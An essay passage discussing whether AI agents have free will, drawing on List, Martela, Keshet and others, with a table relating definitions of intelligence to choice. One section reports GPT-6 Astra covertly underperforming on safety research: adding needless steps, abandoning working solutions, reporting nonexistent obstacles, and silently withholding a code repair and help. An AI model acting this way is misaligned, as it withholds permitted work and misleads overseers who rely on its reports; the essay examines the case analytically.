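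List's own account has three conditions. The agent must act on something like beliefs and desires, have alternatives, and control what it does. Control means that the agent's intentions make the difference to what it does. For example, when you raise your arm to vote yes, you wouldn't have raised it without intending to vote yes, and with that intention you would still have raised it in slightly different circumstances.

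The condition that is hard to meet in a deterministic system is having alternatives. List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description. For example, suppose the brain of a customer at a bar must be in either exact state 1, which always leads to ordering beer, or exact state 2, which always leads to ordering juice. At this level, the customer has no alternatives. But psychological descriptions are less detailed. If "thirsty, likes both, hasn't ordered yet" covers both states, then at that level either drink can follow.

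Tomorrow's weather is open in the same way if all we know is that today is cloudy, and nobody thinks the weather chooses. List can answer that the weather fails another of his conditions because it isn't an agent. A harder objection is that the customer has the same beliefs and desires in both states, so whatever leads him to choose beer isn't one of his reasons, and his choice looks uncomfortably like the random draw. List can say that the customer then forms an intention, which controls the order, but this explains how he controls his arm better than how he controls the choice.

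List denies that his account gives free will to thermostats and chess computers. He would ascribe it only where treating something as a chooser explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. He says we can describe a chess computer as a device with a fixed next move for every position. But there are more than $10^{40}$ possible positions, so nobody could write them all out, and the actual program searches for the move with the best score. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the score to state the rule, the description may still involve choice. His account seems to allow the chess engine a very small amount of free will, which is more plausible given his view that free will comes in degrees.

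### Do AI agents have free will?

Porter, in *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), looked for compatibilist free will in language models, emphasizing whether they respond to reasons. The idea got much more attention when the philosopher Frank Martela, in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), applied List's three conditions to agents built from language models. Martela asks only about what he calls functional free will. Something has it if an observer can't understand what it does without assuming that it makes choices.

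Martela examined Spitenik, an imaginary military drone, and Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft by using a language model to set itself tasks and write code to carry them out. He concluded that both meet all three conditions. According to The Debrief, he considers the approach broadly applicable to current language models, though he studied only these two cases.

The drone adds little evidence because its inventor decides what it can do. Voyager is a more interesting case because it can work out that it needs a better pickaxe and then look for iron. It weighs what to do next and picks these tasks itself, but its designers chose its overall goal, which is to discover as many different things as possible.

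List broadly agrees with Martela but is more cautious about whether existing systems qualify. He also dislikes the phrase "functional free will", because it suggests a lesser version of some physical kind of free will. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, for people as well as machines.

Other critics reject the whole approach. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) summarises their complaint that these systems have no goals independent of their prompts and only mimic agency. List's answer to a similar complaint is that an agent may be active only some of the time, like a hibernating animal. That explains how a system could be an agent despite being inactive between prompts, but it doesn't answer the complaint about goals, because an animal still has its own goals when it wakes.

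Keshet objects that a system doesn't have beliefs just because we can treat it as if it did. He requires that the system's states mean something to the system itself. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22 degrees is faulty, but it doesn't hold a mistaken belief, as a person does who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard. He also requires commitment. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defend breaking them in another, with no way to reconcile the two. This seems a fair criticism of many chatbots, since a person whose convictions changed with every listener would hardly have any. But the problem is a matter of degree, and better memory or training could reduce it.

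Keshet writes about moral responsibility, which requires more than intelligence does. A four-year-old can be intelligent, but no court would try her. Martela wants to blame AI for some of what it does without excusing its makers. In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he compares this to scolding a dog that bites while still holding its owner responsible.

### Aims from outside

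A more popular argument is that machines can't choose because somebody else set their aims and they run deterministically. Rehak (2025) gives a version of it in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, arguing that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal picture of the situation, an alternative outcome, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. In his view, AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically, except where developers deliberately added randomness, as with ChatGPT.

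Nobody chooses their first aims, though. Genes make babies want milk and company, and parents and schools add many more aims before a child can object. What a brain does either follows from its earlier states or is partly random, and the person chose neither. If these facts rule out choice in machines, they also rule it out in people. Some philosophers accept this and say that nobody has free will. Their position is consistent, but it gives up the contrast between people and machines that the argument was supposed to establish.

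Rehak's other requirements might restore the contrast, but each needs its own evidence. He says AI systems have no internal representation at all. List cites a study that counts against this claim, in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found individual units in language models that tracked places and dates. It is much harder to find out whether any AI system is conscious.

Rehak also notes that manufacturers modify a system that doesn't serve its purpose. Upbringing is different, because parents who want their son to take over the farm can't rewrite his aims if he prefers to study art. An agent whose makers can rewrite its aims whenever they like is much less independent than a person, however well it reasons.

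Another difference is that people can revise their aims. The son, for example, may come to think his parents were wrong about what matters. Hegelich and colleagues discuss the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code. It may change its goals only if it can prove that the new ones are better according to the old ones. Hegelich and colleagues think open-ended intelligence must not be limited in this way. But people, like Häggström's paperclip maker, also need an existing standard to judge a new goal. The lawyer who becomes a nurse probably relies on something she already cared about, such as being useful. The difference is that people have many loosely connected ends and can use any of them to criticise the others.

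*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs in which language-model agents were given no task. The agents showed patterns typical of each model rather than random activity, and none asked for greater capabilities. The paper attributes this behaviour to training on human writing rather than to self-awareness. The agents could evidently find something to do, but that is different from having an aim, finding fault with it and giving it up.

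People also usually have something at stake when they choose. The lawyer may lose her house if nursing doesn't pay enough, whereas nothing obvious happens to a language model that gives bad career advice. As with borrowed purposes, this matters less for intelligence than for whether a choice is good or bad *for* the chooser. A doctor advising a stranger has less to lose than the patient but usually judges the options better.

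### Did GPT-6 Astra choose to do worse?

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was behaving oddly on AI safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI then wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study. One task in each pair looked like research on making AI safe, and the other looked like research on making it more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

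OpenAI also read the reasoning Astra wrote while it worked. When OpenAI excluded the runs in which Astra openly refused, the gap fell from 6 percentage points to 5. Excluding those in which it wrote that it would hold back brought the gap to 4.7. The gap fell to 0.75 only when OpenAI also excluded every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

In a few cases the reasoning reads like a choice. During an experiment on training a model to evade monitoring, Astra reasoned that repairing some code might help the experiment proceed, so it left the repair out and didn't tell the researchers. In everyday use at OpenAI, it wrote down a decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25 percent of safety requests and 0.11 percent of capabilities requests.

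Most of the gap remains when those runs are removed, so it isn't like that. An employee with qualms about a project may also get less done without deciding to. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes Marcus Williams as saying there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Williams offers a simpler explanation, that the model finds the tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits his explanation.

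To call this a choice in the sense of weighing reasons, we would need to know that Astra would have done the work without the doubt, and would hold back again with it in similar circumstances. OpenAI's figures fit this but don't establish it, because they come from sorting runs afterwards, not from changing the doubt. Something about the safety tasks might cause both the doubt and the poor work.

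Researchers could give Astra the same task with good evidence that the experiment is authorised and sealed off from the outside world, and again with equally soothing words that don't bear on the danger. If the doubts and the gap disappeared only with the evidence, and returned when the researchers withdrew it, it would be fair to say that Astra was holding back for a reason. The researchers would have to test its silence about the gap separately, because an agent can have a reason to leave something out without having a reason to hide the omission.

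How Astra acquired the habit wouldn't settle the matter. IT之家 reports that the gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, and that one of the automatic graders tended to score silent withholding higher than either refusing or finishing the job. OpenAI couldn't establish that this was the cause. Even if it was, Astra may still withhold for a reason, just as a child may still dawdle for a reason after learning that it gets her into less trouble than saying no.

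None of this would show that Astra chose its goals. Its caution probably came from training, and most likely conflicted with doing what the user asked. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as such, but couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in Astra's written reasoning.

### What the definitions require

The definitions of intelligence differ a good deal in how much choice they need.

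| Definition of intelligence | Choice it requires |
|---|---|
| Producing more of the same kind (Ng) | None, since a photocopier passes |
| Success across environments (Legg and Hutter) | Selecting by a rule, for any high score |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Selecting by a rule that improves with experience |
| Adapting with too little knowledge and time (Wang) | The same, and selecting what to work on first |
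| Predicting and benefiting (Chen) | Selecting by a rule, and perhaps having something at stake |
| Doing almost all human cognitive tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Weighing reasons, or getting the same results without it |
| Reflecting on goals and revising them (Müller and Cannon) | Choosing ends |

Jaeger also requires a general intelligence to set its own goals. So does Guan, in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, a student thesis that defines intelligence as the ability to adapt one's motivations. Guan argues that people can succeed without intelligence, like a pupil who gets the right answer by blindly following a procedure, or someone who gets rich because house prices rose. Those are good examples, but the pupil lacks an understanding of why the procedure works, which she could gain without changing any of her aims.

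Weighing reasons is more plausibly part of intelligence, at least general intelligence, because new situations contain considerations that nobody listed in advance. An agent that can't take them into account will make mistakes, as the trip planner would have if it had ignored the train.

No definition in the table requires that the agent could have done otherwise. A grandmaster's brilliant sacrifice is just as good a move even if, given the exact state of her brain, she was always going to play it.
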